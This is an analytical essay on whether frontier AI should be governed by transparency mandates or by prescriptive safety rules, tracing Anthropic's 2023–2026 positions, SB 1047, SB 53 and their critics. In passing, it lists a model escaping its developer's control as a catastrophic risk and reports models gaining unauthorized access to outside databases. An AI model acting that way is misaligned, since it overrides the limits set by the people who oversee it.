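# The immature-science argument for transparency mandates over prescriptive AI safety rules

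## Safety frameworks and the ways a law can treat them

The companies that build the most capable AI models write plans for preventing those models from causing mass harm, and the major companies publish theirs. A legislature that wants to regulate these companies can require them to publish and follow their plans, impose a general duty of care, write particular safeguards into law, or require official permission before each release.

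The immature-science argument holds that nobody yet understands how to test and safeguard frontier AI well enough for a statute to name the right safeguards, so the law should compel disclosure and honesty and leave the content of safety plans to the companies. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued this in 2024 and 2025. Its position changed in June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block releases.

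### Developers, risks and documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify these companies by computing power and money. California's SB 53, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the law's duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which are those whose gross revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceed $500 million a year.

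The same law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Information that the public can already get in much the same form does not count. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the think tank CSIS, found that the EU also counts violations of rights and damage to the environment.

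A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. To test for help with biological weapons, a developer might set a harmless laboratory task to people with little training, let half of them use the model and half only the internet, and compare how far each group gets. Deciding what result should cause alarm is hard. One of OpenAI's thresholds, from December 2023, was "meaningfully improved assistance" that would let anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, create a threat of this kind. Anthropic's, from September 2023, was whether access to a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse. Reasonable people will disagree about what either phrase covers, as the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Scaling AI Safely*.

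A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Typically, if tests show that a model has crossed a stated capability threshold, the developer applies stated safeguards before going further. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, with help from the evaluation group now called METR. In that version, the company committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. OpenAI followed in December with a framework under which it would deploy only models that it scored at "medium" risk or below after safeguards were in place. Companies and statutes also call these plans preparedness frameworks, frontier AI frameworks, or safety and security protocols, among other names.

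A system card summarizes the tests, results and safeguards for a particular model, and the developer publishes it when the model is released. A risk report covers the developer's models together and estimates the danger that remains after safeguards. *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes that the law require a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator is an outside body that examines the models and the developer's claims about risk and gives its own assessment.

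### One model under four kinds of rule

Suppose a developer's tests suggest, but don't establish, that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. The kind of rule in force determines what the developer must do next, what an official has to know, and what counts as a breach. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a study of regulatory approaches to frontier AI, separates the choice of how specific a requirement should be from the choice of who should specify it.

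Under a transparency mandate, the developer decides nearly all of the specifics. It must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for biological danger and how it responds to a bad result. It must then follow that framework and publish a truthful summary of the tests when it releases the model. An official can enforce the mandate by comparing what the developer promised with what it did, without having to judge how much help to a novice is too much or whether a filter on biology questions works. The developer breaks the law if it publishes nothing, misdescribes its results or skips a test that its framework requires, but it can legally release a model under a lax threshold if it discloses that threshold and complies with it.

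A developer that did this would risk liability under a standard of care, which is a legal duty to take reasonable but unspecified measures against a harm. The company still chooses its tests and its filter, but it must defend them if challenged, and a court can find them inadequate even if the company followed its own framework exactly. The regulator, and ultimately a judge, must therefore know what a careful developer would have done with the same evidence. Where the science is thin, they will probably rely heavily on what rival companies do. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the considerations for judging reasonable care included whether a developer's framework was inferior, comparable or superior to those of companies with comparably powerful models. This comparison was relevant but not conclusive, so a company with lax practices would not automatically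 have been excused because its rivals were lax too.

A prescriptive rule specifies the required safeguard, test or threshold. For the weapon case, a legislature might order a trial with a fixed number of novices, set how much their results must improve to trigger further duties, and require a filter that stops a fixed share of dangerous requests. Violations are easy to spot because an inspector can check whether the trial took place and whether the filter runs. But the drafters must know beforehand that the trial measures real danger and that the filter reduces it. If they are wrong, one developer can comply fully and still release a dangerous model, while another breaks the law by using a better safeguard of a different design. The Federation of American Scientists similarly worried that if safety frameworks included too many numbers while the science was still developing, developers might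 follow checklists that soon go out of date and stop using their own judgment.

If the law requires approval before release, the developer submits its evidence to an authority and breaks the law if it releases the model without permission. Amodei compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of aircraft. The authority has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and whether this model, with its filter running, falls below that level. It doesn't need to know which filter is best, because the developer can use any safeguard that lowers the risk enough. How demanding approval is depends on what the authority examines. If it checks only that the reports are complete, approval is close to a transparency mandate with a waiting period, but if it judges how dangerous the model is, it needs tests it can trust.

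### SB 1047 and SB 53

Actual bills mix these kinds of rules. SB 1047 would have applied mainly to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Its core was a standard of care. Developers would have had to take reasonable care against mass-casualty weapons and comparable harms, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling them. The bill also required a published safety framework and, from 2026, yearly outside audits. Its most prescriptive rule required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and promptly. CSIS counts this "kill switch" among the bill's most controversial provisions, and found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

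SB 1047 had no approval step. A developer would have had up to 30 days after release to send its first statement of compliance to the state's Attorney General. But the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order against a violation without waiting for an injury. This is a form of pre-harm enforcement, which means imposing penalties or orders on a developer for inadequate safety before any harm has happened. Negligence suits normally come after the damage.

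Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offered principles for legislation under the motto "trust but verify".

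SB 53 came out of that report. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It is close to a pure transparency mandate. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, from capability thresholds to the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic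 risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. SB 53 does not prescribe specific safeguards, require outside audits or prohibit any release, though it directs a state department to recommend updates to its definitions each year.

SB 53's force comes mainly from requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, argued that companies could no longer quietly abandon their commitments. A developer may still weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic now has two documents, a compliance framework for SB 53 and similar laws, and the RSP, which it keeps as a voluntary policy that may go beyond the legal requirements. Which promises a company puts in which document may matter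 a good deal.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires outside evaluation. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), California has no substantive standard yet that a frontier model must meet before release. Recommendations of November 18, 2026 would change that. They include state-written baseline standards, compulsory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

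### Uncertainty about the risks and uncertainty about the safeguards

People who call the science of AI safety young may mean that the risks are uncertain, because nobody knows which harms AI will make possible, or when. Or they may mean that the safeguards are uncertain, because nobody knows how to measure a risk, or which measures reduce it and by how much. The *International AI Safety Report*, in a passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, warned that early measures based on limited evidence might turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". These words roughly match the two uncertainties, since a measure is unnecessary if the danger never arrives and ineffective if the danger arrives and the measure fails to stop it.

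In the weapon example, someone uncertain about the risks doubts that any model will soon give a novice meaningful help. Someone convinced of the danger can still be uncertain about the safeguards, because the trial with novices may be too short or too artificial, and a determined user may find a wording that the filter misses. Measurement belongs with the safeguards because developers use test results to decide which models need protection, and if a test misses the danger, they leave the filter off.

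Doubt about whether a harm is coming is a reason to hold back or gather evidence first. When everyone expects the harm but the remedies are uncertain, that uncertainty is a poor reason to do nothing, but a fairly good reason to keep particular remedies out of the law. A prescriptive rule therefore requires confidence about both the harm and the remedy. A standard of care requires confidence that the danger is real but allows some doubt about the remedies, because what counts as reasonable changes as knowledge grows. Approval before release depends heavily on measurement, at least where the authority judges the risk itself. A transparency mandate requires the least confidence about harms and remedies, though even SB 53 had to start from a list of harms worth assessing.

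Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear to Anthropic that AI might one day be capable of producing biological weapons, but less clear what exact form the risks would take and how best to test for and mitigate them.

Better evidence about AI's risks does not guarantee better evidence about which safeguards work. In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists judged that the models of the day added no catastrophic risk beyond existing levels, and that no empirical studies showed whether safeguards would prevent such risks. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that once-hypothetical risks had become documented concerns, because models had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Such incidents provide a good deal of evidence about what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about which safeguards a law should require.

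## Anthropic's argument in 2024 and 2025, step by step

Anthropic made the immature-science argument in pieces, across two letters about SB 1047, several blog posts and an outline for a transparency law. Put in order, the pieces form an argument with six premises.

1. Best practices are still research questions. Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the California Assembly's appropriations committee, in a letter of July 23, that AI safety was "a nascent field where best practices are the subject of original scientific research". Its evidence was its own RSP. Senior staff, including Amodei, had spent months drafting the policy, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities.

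2. A rule written now will probably name the wrong measures. In the same letter Anthropic saw a "substantial risk" that the bill and the state agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), a blog post of July 7, added that evaluation methods "become outdated within months", so even a rule that started out right would soon go wrong.

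3. Statutes are hard to correct. This premise comes from Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), a post from March of that year, which called regulations "accretive": they pile up, and legislators rarely remove them. The July 2024 letter warned of "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

4. Developers know most about what works. The July letter complained that the state agencies had no firsthand experience of building frontier models. In a second letter, sent to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote that AI companies were "currently better positioned than most other actors" to work out which practices reduce risk.

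5. Publication lets good practice spread and gives lawmakers evidence. Anthropic predicted in July 2024 that best practices would emerge as companies published their frameworks and revised them. Responding in March 2025 to a draft of the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Anthropic called transparency a "low-cost, high-impact means of growing the evidence base". By July 2025 it was arguing that disclosures could help policymakers decide whether they needed further regulation at all.

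6. The state can punish lying without knowing what is safe. Anthropic did not put it in those words, but its proposals depend on it. The July 2024 letter would have confined most enforcement before any harm to honesty and transparency, and the July 2025 post would have made it illegal for a developer to lie about compliance with its own framework.

Anthropic concluded from these claims that the law should require developers to publish a safety framework and be honest about it, but should let them decide what it contains. The claims about research, error, rigidity and expertise are reasons to keep officials from choosing safeguards, while those about publication and lying give reason to think a law can still be useful.

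### The same premise in 2023

A year before the SB 1047 letters, Anthropic took the same view of the science but asked for much stricter rules. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee that the science of testing and auditing AI was "in its infancy", far behind the equivalent for cars and airplanes. He still recommended that new models should have to pass a rigorous battery of safety tests before release, and suggested that Congress could make this compulsory. He accepted that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. To improve the science, he proposed funding research on measurement, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, overseeing the tests.

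Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment*, sent to a federal telecommunications agency in June 2023, has the same combination. The company urged policymakers not to define "static standards" for AI accountability, because auditors and developers were still researching together how to draw out a model's hidden abilities. Yet it also wanted the law to require outside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) before release, and to impose existing software security standards, which it named. It said good outside red teaming had to be developed before the law made it a condition of release, since most of the people who could do the work were employees of AI companies. It opposed any rule requiring developers to make their models' inner workings fully understandable, because no developer could comply.

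By March 2024 Anthropic's tone was more cautious. It still expected the law to require some form of third-party testing eventually, and it called self-governance insufficient because each company was making its own decisions about its models. But it now said it wanted a "minimal viable policy", and that it wasn't obvious which standards would suit the AI systems of the time.

The immaturity of the science is therefore not enough to support the argument. Someone who thinks testing is immature can reasonably want the science to develop under a mandate, as Amodei did in 2023. To justify a law that doesn't prescribe the content of frameworks, Anthropic also had to claim that the state would choose badly, would be slow to fix its mistakes, and knew less than the companies it was regulating. Those claims are as much about government as about AI, and Anthropic's main evidence for them in July 2024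 was two product launches under its own policy.

### From liability to disclosure alone

Although the premises stayed much the same through 2024 and 2025, the law that Anthropic wanted them to support got weaker.

In July 2024, SB 1047 was stricter than the version Newsom later vetoed. It required enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and it would have created a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, whose guidance developers would have had to consider. The state could have sued for large penalties before any harm occurred. Anthropic objected to all of these provisions and proposed an alternative it called deterrence, under which developers would write and publish their own frameworks. If a framework that fell short of best practices materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had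 misused the model.

Anthropic called this liability clause the core of its proposal. It reasoned that a court would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that the developer has a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them. A court would consider the quality of the developer's framework when deciding whether it had used reasonable care. A company could still write a lax framework, but the risk of liability would give it a financial reason to write a better one.

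Anthropic wanted to keep some enforcement before harm occurred. The state could still have acted against a developer that failed to publish or implement its framework or that made materially false statements. It could also have acted when there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety, which would have required an official to recognize the danger before anyone was hurt.

Deterrence works poorly on a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary, because it will not spend much to avoid being sued over it. In the July letter, Anthropic presented this as an advantage, writing that honest skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, though "at their own peril". But in a mass-casualty event most of the peril would fall on other people, and the damages could easily exceed what the company could pay. Two pages earlier, Anthropic had written that the private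 sector lacked adequate incentives to manage these risks.

Legislators adopted many of the amendments. They dropped the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before harm. In the August letter, which Amodei signed, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Of its remaining concerns, it gave most space to the enforcement before harm that the bill still allowed. Auditors would have to assess compliance with the duty of reasonable care, under conditions set by a state agency, and the Attorney General could seek a court order before any harm occurred, which Anthropic called "a vector for overreach". It also complained that legislators had not addressed other objections, including those to customer checks by cloud providers, short deadlines for reporting incidents and broad whistleblower protections. It thought the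 burdens would probably be manageable if the state showed restraint.

The August letter is the most balanced of these texts. In it, Anthropic wrote that the youth of the field was a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early, but also a reason to push companies to develop the science, since otherwise they might invest only in making their models more powerful. Anthropic also came closest in this letter to giving an end date for its argument. It wrote that prescriptive frameworks often make more sense in mature industries such as aerospace and automobiles, and that one could make more sense for AI when best practices were better established, perhaps "in as little as 2-3 years".

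Counted from the letter, that forecast points to some time between August 2026 and August 2027 at the earliest. In the same letter, Anthropic expected that serious misuse might be possible in "as little as 1-3 years". By these estimates, serious misuse could become possible a year before anyone knew what rules to write. Anthropic acknowledged that something other than prescriptive rules would have to restrain developers in the meantime, because with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face nothing harder than public disapproval. It listed stronger liability, private regulators and insurance as ways to add pressure on companies. It did not say how anyone would tell that best practices had settled, which left it open to the later charge that it was postponing real requirements indefinitely.

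Anthropic's October 2024 post *The case for targeted regulation* repeated the concession in almost the same words and added to the list of remedies. Regulators could name the threats that every framework must address and let each company work out how, or they could set standards for the frameworks themselves. Setting standards is close to writing a prescriptive rule and is hard to reconcile with the July warning that the state would simply be wrong. Anthropic said it was uncertain about the mechanism and cared mainly that it be flexible. It also wanted some way to verify that companies' published statements were accurate. It described frameworks like the RSP as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, and urged governments to act within eighteen months.

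Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, the two-page outline published with the July 2025 post, omits the incentives proposed nine months earlier. It would require a developer to write, publish and follow a framework, issue a system card with each new model and certify its own compliance. The developer's framework would have to describe its evaluations and safeguards, name a responsible officer and explain how the developer can change the framework. The outline would also ban intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations after giving the developer 30 days to correct them.

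The outline doesn't reward good frameworks or penalize bad ones. It has no liability clause, no duty of reasonable care, no outside audit and no minimum standard for any test or safeguard. The closest thing to a basis for penalizing a bad framework is the requirement that it set out how the company assesses and mitigates "unreasonable" catastrophic risks. An ambitious attorney general might argue that a worthless plan doesn't do that, but the outline doesn't define "unreasonable".

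Penalties for broken promises also give companies a reason to promise less. Under the 2024 design, liability for a poor framework would have countered that incentive. In 2025, only concern for reputation and possible negligence liability after a disaster remained to counter it. Anthropic hoped that publication would let the public tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones, and it noted that a statute would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they were then making voluntarily. That is a real gain, because until then no law in the United States required frontier developers to have a framework.

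The outline also contains a small example of the problem it was meant to avoid. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and models that act against the intentions of their developers and users. It leaves out people using a model to mount cyberattacks, a danger both 2024 letters had named, so a law copied word for word from the outline would have missed that risk. By June 2026 Amodei was citing cybersecurity as the emblematic case of AI's risks becoming undeniable.

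Anthropic presented its 2025 proposal as an interim step while industry, governments and academics worked out agreed standards, which it thought could take "months to years". That explains why the proposal omitted fixed standards, but not why it omitted liability, which needs no agreed standard in advance and which Anthropic had called the core of its position a year before. Politics is a likelier reason the incentives disappeared. Axios's report on the proposal described a Trump administration focused on competition and uninterested in strict rules, and called transparency a light-touch approach. Amodei wrote in 2026 that measures such as transparency laws were not enough but had "felt like all that was possible". If politics was the reason, we can infer little about the science from the differences between the 2024 and 2025 proposals.

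When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that the bill worked through disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's SB 1047. Yet in August 2024 it had praised SB 1047 for requiring companies to have a safety framework "whose details are up to them". The final version of SB 1047 mainly required reasonable care and, apart from the shutdown requirement, contained few technical mandates. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, Amodei's own position was more mixed than the endorsement: he thought SB 53 could go further, but had worried about how prescriptive SB 1047 was.

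### The 95 percent estimate

A footnote to Amodei's June 2026 essay gives the most concrete support for the claim that fixed rules misfire. If Anthropic gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements for future models, he wrote, a very likely outcome is that 95% of the compliance effort goes to requirements of little importance, while some of the biggest risks turn out not to be on the list. He added that the company had seen this happen multiple times in voluntary frameworks such as the RSP.

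This is an insider's estimate. Amodei has seen the work from a position that hardly anyone outside a few companies shares, and his report is good evidence that the problem exists. It is much weaker evidence about its size. He gives no staff hours and no list of the requirements that proved useless, and 95% reads like a round number for "nearly all". A breakdown of hours by requirement, with a note of what each one caught, would let outsiders check it. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in light compliance work. On the other hand, Amodei made the remark in an essay that asked for stricter regulation of his own company, so he had less reason to exaggerate than he would have had while lobbying over SB 1047. (He did have a past position to defend, and the footnote cites his SB 1047 letters.)

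Even if the figure is accurate, it measures only wasted work. If the remaining 5% of the work prevented a serious misuse, the list was still worth having. The second half of the remark is a stronger objection to prescriptive rules, because a company that spends its effort on the wrong items may have little left for a risk that isn't on the list.

Anthropic's own staff wrote the list. They had the firsthand experience that, according to the July 2024 letter, state agencies lacked, and by Amodei's account they still chose badly. That strengthens the case against a statutory list, since legislators would presumably do worse. It also weakens the claim that developers know what works, since they may not know very much even if they know more than anyone else.

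A company's main advantage over a legislature is that it can correct its rules faster. Anthropic can rewrite the RSP when a requirement proves useless, and it has since issued a third version, while California would have to pass another bill. The argument therefore depends mostly on how hard it is for legislatures to change laws, which can vary with how a law is designed. A statute that required an agency to revise the rules every year would be less vulnerable to Amodei's objection than one that fixed the rules in its text.

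In July 2024 Anthropic asked California to remove a proposed agency, the Frontier Model Division, from SB 1047. It argued that the division would have a broad and vague mandate, no experience of building frontier models, and enough latitude to harm startups if its opinions or politics inclined it to. These worries are reasonable, but legislatures usually avoid rigid statutes by delegating the details to an agency, and Anthropic objected to both the rigidity and the delegation. The only power it would have given an existing agency was to raise the threshold for covered models, so that the law would apply to fewer models as knowledge grew.

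### Hayek and Collingridge

Amodei's essay also connects the argument to two older ideas about regulation. The first, which he attributes to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic tradeoffs, so their rules tend to be both ineffective and burdensome.

Hayek was originally arguing against central planning, in the 1940s. He argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, who each know about local circumstances that change daily and often can't be written down. No planning office could collect all this knowledge, but markets can use it because prices summarize it for everyone deciding what to buy or make.

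The idea only partly fits frontier AI. Knowledge about safeguards does sit outside government, and some of it is practical skill that is hard to put into a report. The 2023 comment made that point about prompting a model to bring out its capabilities. But a few companies hold most of this knowledge, so officials have only a few places to ask. Anthropic itself suggested obtaining it through staff exchanges between companies and auditors, and through requirements to disclose test methods and results. It also warned that relying on developers' expertise creates conflicts of interest.

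The larger mismatch is that Hayek's theory also relies on prices, which give a baker who knows about flour a reason to use that knowledge well. No comparable price reflects how much a developer's model adds to the risk of a pandemic, and most of the people who would bear that risk are not the developer's customers. Hayek's point supports the claim that officials know less than developers, but it doesn't show that developers will act on what they know. This is why the liability clause in the July 2024 proposal mattered so much.

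The second idea is the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. Society can easily change a technology's course early on, when it can't yet foresee the effects. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Amodei describes the dilemma as the difficulty of anticipating a technology's impacts until it is too late to manage them easily.

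The Collingridge dilemma is as much a reason to act early as to wait, though people often cite it as a reason to wait. Anthropic's third premise is that laws become hard to change, and Collingridge described the same problem with technologies. A legislature that waits for better evidence avoids locking in a bad rule, but products and dependencies may meanwhile become established that later rules can't easily reach. The sensible response is to learn faster and keep the ability to change course. Transparency mandates help with learning, and Amodei says as much when he describes them, along with export controls on chips, as attempts to preserve options and prepare for a fast reaction.

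Transparency mandates do less to help the government respond. If disclosures reveal a serious danger, the government still has to pass a law or use an existing power, and Amodei complains in the same essay that Congress can take several years to act. A legislature that took the dilemma seriously might pair disclosure with powers that take effect only once there is evidence of serious danger, but the July 2025 outline included no such powers.

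### Which rules the premises count against

The argument is fairly strong against a prescriptive rule. If nobody knows which trial measures the danger of a weapon or which filter reduces it, and mistakes take years to correct, then writing a trial and a filter into a statute is a poor bet. But a mediocre rule may still be better than what a careless developer would do without one, and the six premises include no estimate of that benefit.

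Most of the same premises provide little reason to oppose a standard of care. The risk of naming the wrong measures hardly applies, because a duty of reasonable care doesn't specify any. The difficulty of correcting statutes is only a weak objection, because what counts as reasonable care can change with practice without an amendment, although court decisions can also become hard to change.

Because the science is immature and practice is unsettled, a developer can't easily predict what a court will call reasonable, and it may spend money on whatever looks good in litigation. A bigger problem is that a judge or an attorney general would be second-guessing developers, who understand the systems better. Courts face the same difficulty with surgeons and engineers and rely on expert witnesses, but in AI many of the best witnesses would work for the defendant or its competitors.

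The claims about publication and lying don't count against a standard of care, because a law can require both disclosure and reasonable care, as SB 1047 did. The published frameworks would also help a court see what careful companies do. Honesty is harder to enforce than Anthropic assumes, because an official first has to find out that a claimed test never took place. In its October 2024 post, Anthropic called for a way to verify companies' statements, but its 2025 outline left this to self-certification and whistleblowers.

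In its July 2024 proposal, Anthropic already conceded much of the case for a standard of care. Under the proposal, a court would decide after a catastrophe whether the developer's framework had fallen short of best practices. If a court can do that, best practices can't be wholly unknowable. Anthropic could reasonably reply that judging is easier afterwards. Investigators then know which safeguard failed and can ask whether a careful company would have had a better one, whereas an official judging beforehand has to weigh every way a model might cause harm, including ways nobody has thought of.

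That reply supports caution about close calls, but it doesn't justify exempting from enforcement a developer that runs no biological tests on a highly capable model or keeps the model's weights on a poorly secured server. An official could identify such failures before any harm occurred, without settling any research questions. Ruling out even this enforcement would require the further premise that nobody outside the companies can tell a hopeless framework from a decent one. Anthropic did not believe that in October 2024, when it suggested that governments compare frameworks and hold companies to account for those "obviously operating beneath the bar".

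## The critics' case that disclosure alone postpones real requirements

Even an official who can tell a hopeless safety framework from a decent one can do little about it if the law lets the state punish AI developers only for failing to disclose, lying or breaking their commitments. In 2025 Anthropic presented such a law as a stopgap, but critics doubted that anything would follow it. They include AI safety researchers, an advocacy group, a research institute that wants much broader limits on the industry, and a law professor who is skeptical of AI regulation in general. Their reasons differ, and some are better than others.

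### No test for when the science is ready

Immature science is a good reason to wait only if someone can tell when it has matured. Anthropic called transparency an interim step and guessed that prescriptive rules might suit AI in as little as 2–3 years, but it did not say what result would show that the science had matured. It could have named a level of agreement between independent evaluators, for example, or a safeguard that outside attackers failed to break for a year. Without such a test, anyone could make the same argument in 2027 or 2035, whatever researchers had found by then.

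Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, made this objection to a related proposal. Seventeen researchers had argued in 2024 that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that commit them heavily. They set four milestones: a taxonomy of risks, research on how much danger AI adds to what people can already do, a taxonomy of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues called the milestones "unworkably vague". They pointed out that a public database of AI risks already existed when the proposal came out, and said that if it didn't meet the first milestone, it was unclear what would.

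Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, noticed a similar pattern among writers who opposed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) bill. They agreed that AI could cause mass-casualty disasters and that targeted laws were needed, but they opposed the targeted laws on offer. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, Salib (2025) replied that rejecting an available law makes sense only if its opponents can describe a better one and have reason to expect it. These writers were waiting for Congress rather than for science, but the reply applies equally to both reasons for waiting.

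Anthropic's own explanation of why the science is immature makes the problem worse. It said that evaluation methods go out of date within months because the technology moves so fast. If that is the cause, the passing of time will not cure it. Aerospace and automobiles, Anthropic's examples of industries where prescriptive rules work, change slowly enough for an inspector's manual to stay useful for years. If AI keeps its pace, the premise could stay true indefinitely, however dangerous the models become. (Some methods may last longer than others. A procedure for checking a company's claims might outlive any particular test.)

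A legislature that waits for the science before it creates an agency must then spend more time setting that agency up. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's Suggested SB-1047 Amendments* (2024), a LessWrong forum post, argued that if very powerful AI was two or three years away, governments had to start building the administration to oversee it at once, because that would itself take two or three years.

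Anthropic can answer that it eventually stopped making the argument. In June 2026 it asked for mandatory testing and a power to block releases, which is good evidence that it did not mean to defer real requirements forever. This is a weaker defense of the argument itself, because Anthropic changed its mind in response to the speed of AI progress, not because the science had matured. In the framework it published that month, it still called the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI young, and said that a mature system of independent evaluators did not yet exist. A legislator who had followed the reasoning in the 2024 letters might therefore still be waiting to impose requirements.

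### A framework that promises nothing

Even if the interim is short, a disclosure law might achieve very little during it, because the law sets no minimum for what a company discloses. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that under California's law, a large developer could publish a framework saying in effect that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. A developer that had made a serious commitment could drop it by publishing an updated policy.

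The first example is slightly exaggerated. According to *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026), SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A page stating that the company does nothing would hardly meet that definition, and California's Attorney General could probably win a case over it. But a developer could meet the definition with a few thin procedures. Gluck notes that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing a company must do to comply.

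The second example is accurate, because the justification a company publishes when it weakens its framework does not need an official's approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation showed that the law permits companies to weaken their frameworks this way, but did not show that any have done so.

The missing minimum is one of four gaps the group found in SB 53, which it otherwise considered a good first step. Another is that nobody routinely checks whether companies keep their promises. Enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and the group expected it to reach only fairly egregious cases.

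The third gap concerns updating. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably amend SB 53 when it needs to, but Congress can take years to change a law even when most people agree that it should. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wanted any federal version to let an agency adjust which developers the law covers and what they must report. The group accepted Anthropic's warning that statutes are hard to correct. Anthropic had concluded from this that statutes should contain little, but the group concluded that somebody should have the power to correct them.

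The last gap is emergency response. SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in public use, unless the developer's own framework promises that it will. The law also gives officials no special power to step in. Governor Newsom, who signed it, said it "does a little, not enough".

Anthropic answered the charge of emptiness in its endorsement of SB 53, saying that companies would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. Publicity has some value, because journalists, customers and rival companies can all read a weak framework, and legislators can cite it as strong evidence for a stricter law. The penalties are less impressive. Late in the bill's passage, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.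 For a company that just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of annual revenue per violation, and for the leading developers it is far less. The penalties also don't apply to commitments that a company leaves out of its framework.

Other states have since narrowed some of these gaps. The Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires yearly independent audits, as ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reported. This largely closes the verification gap for the companies the law covers. New York's final law lets a state financial regulator write rules, which helps with updating. The lack of a minimum standard is harder to fix by either route, because an auditor can confirm that a company kept its promises without showing that the promises were adequate.

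### A weak law in place of a strong one

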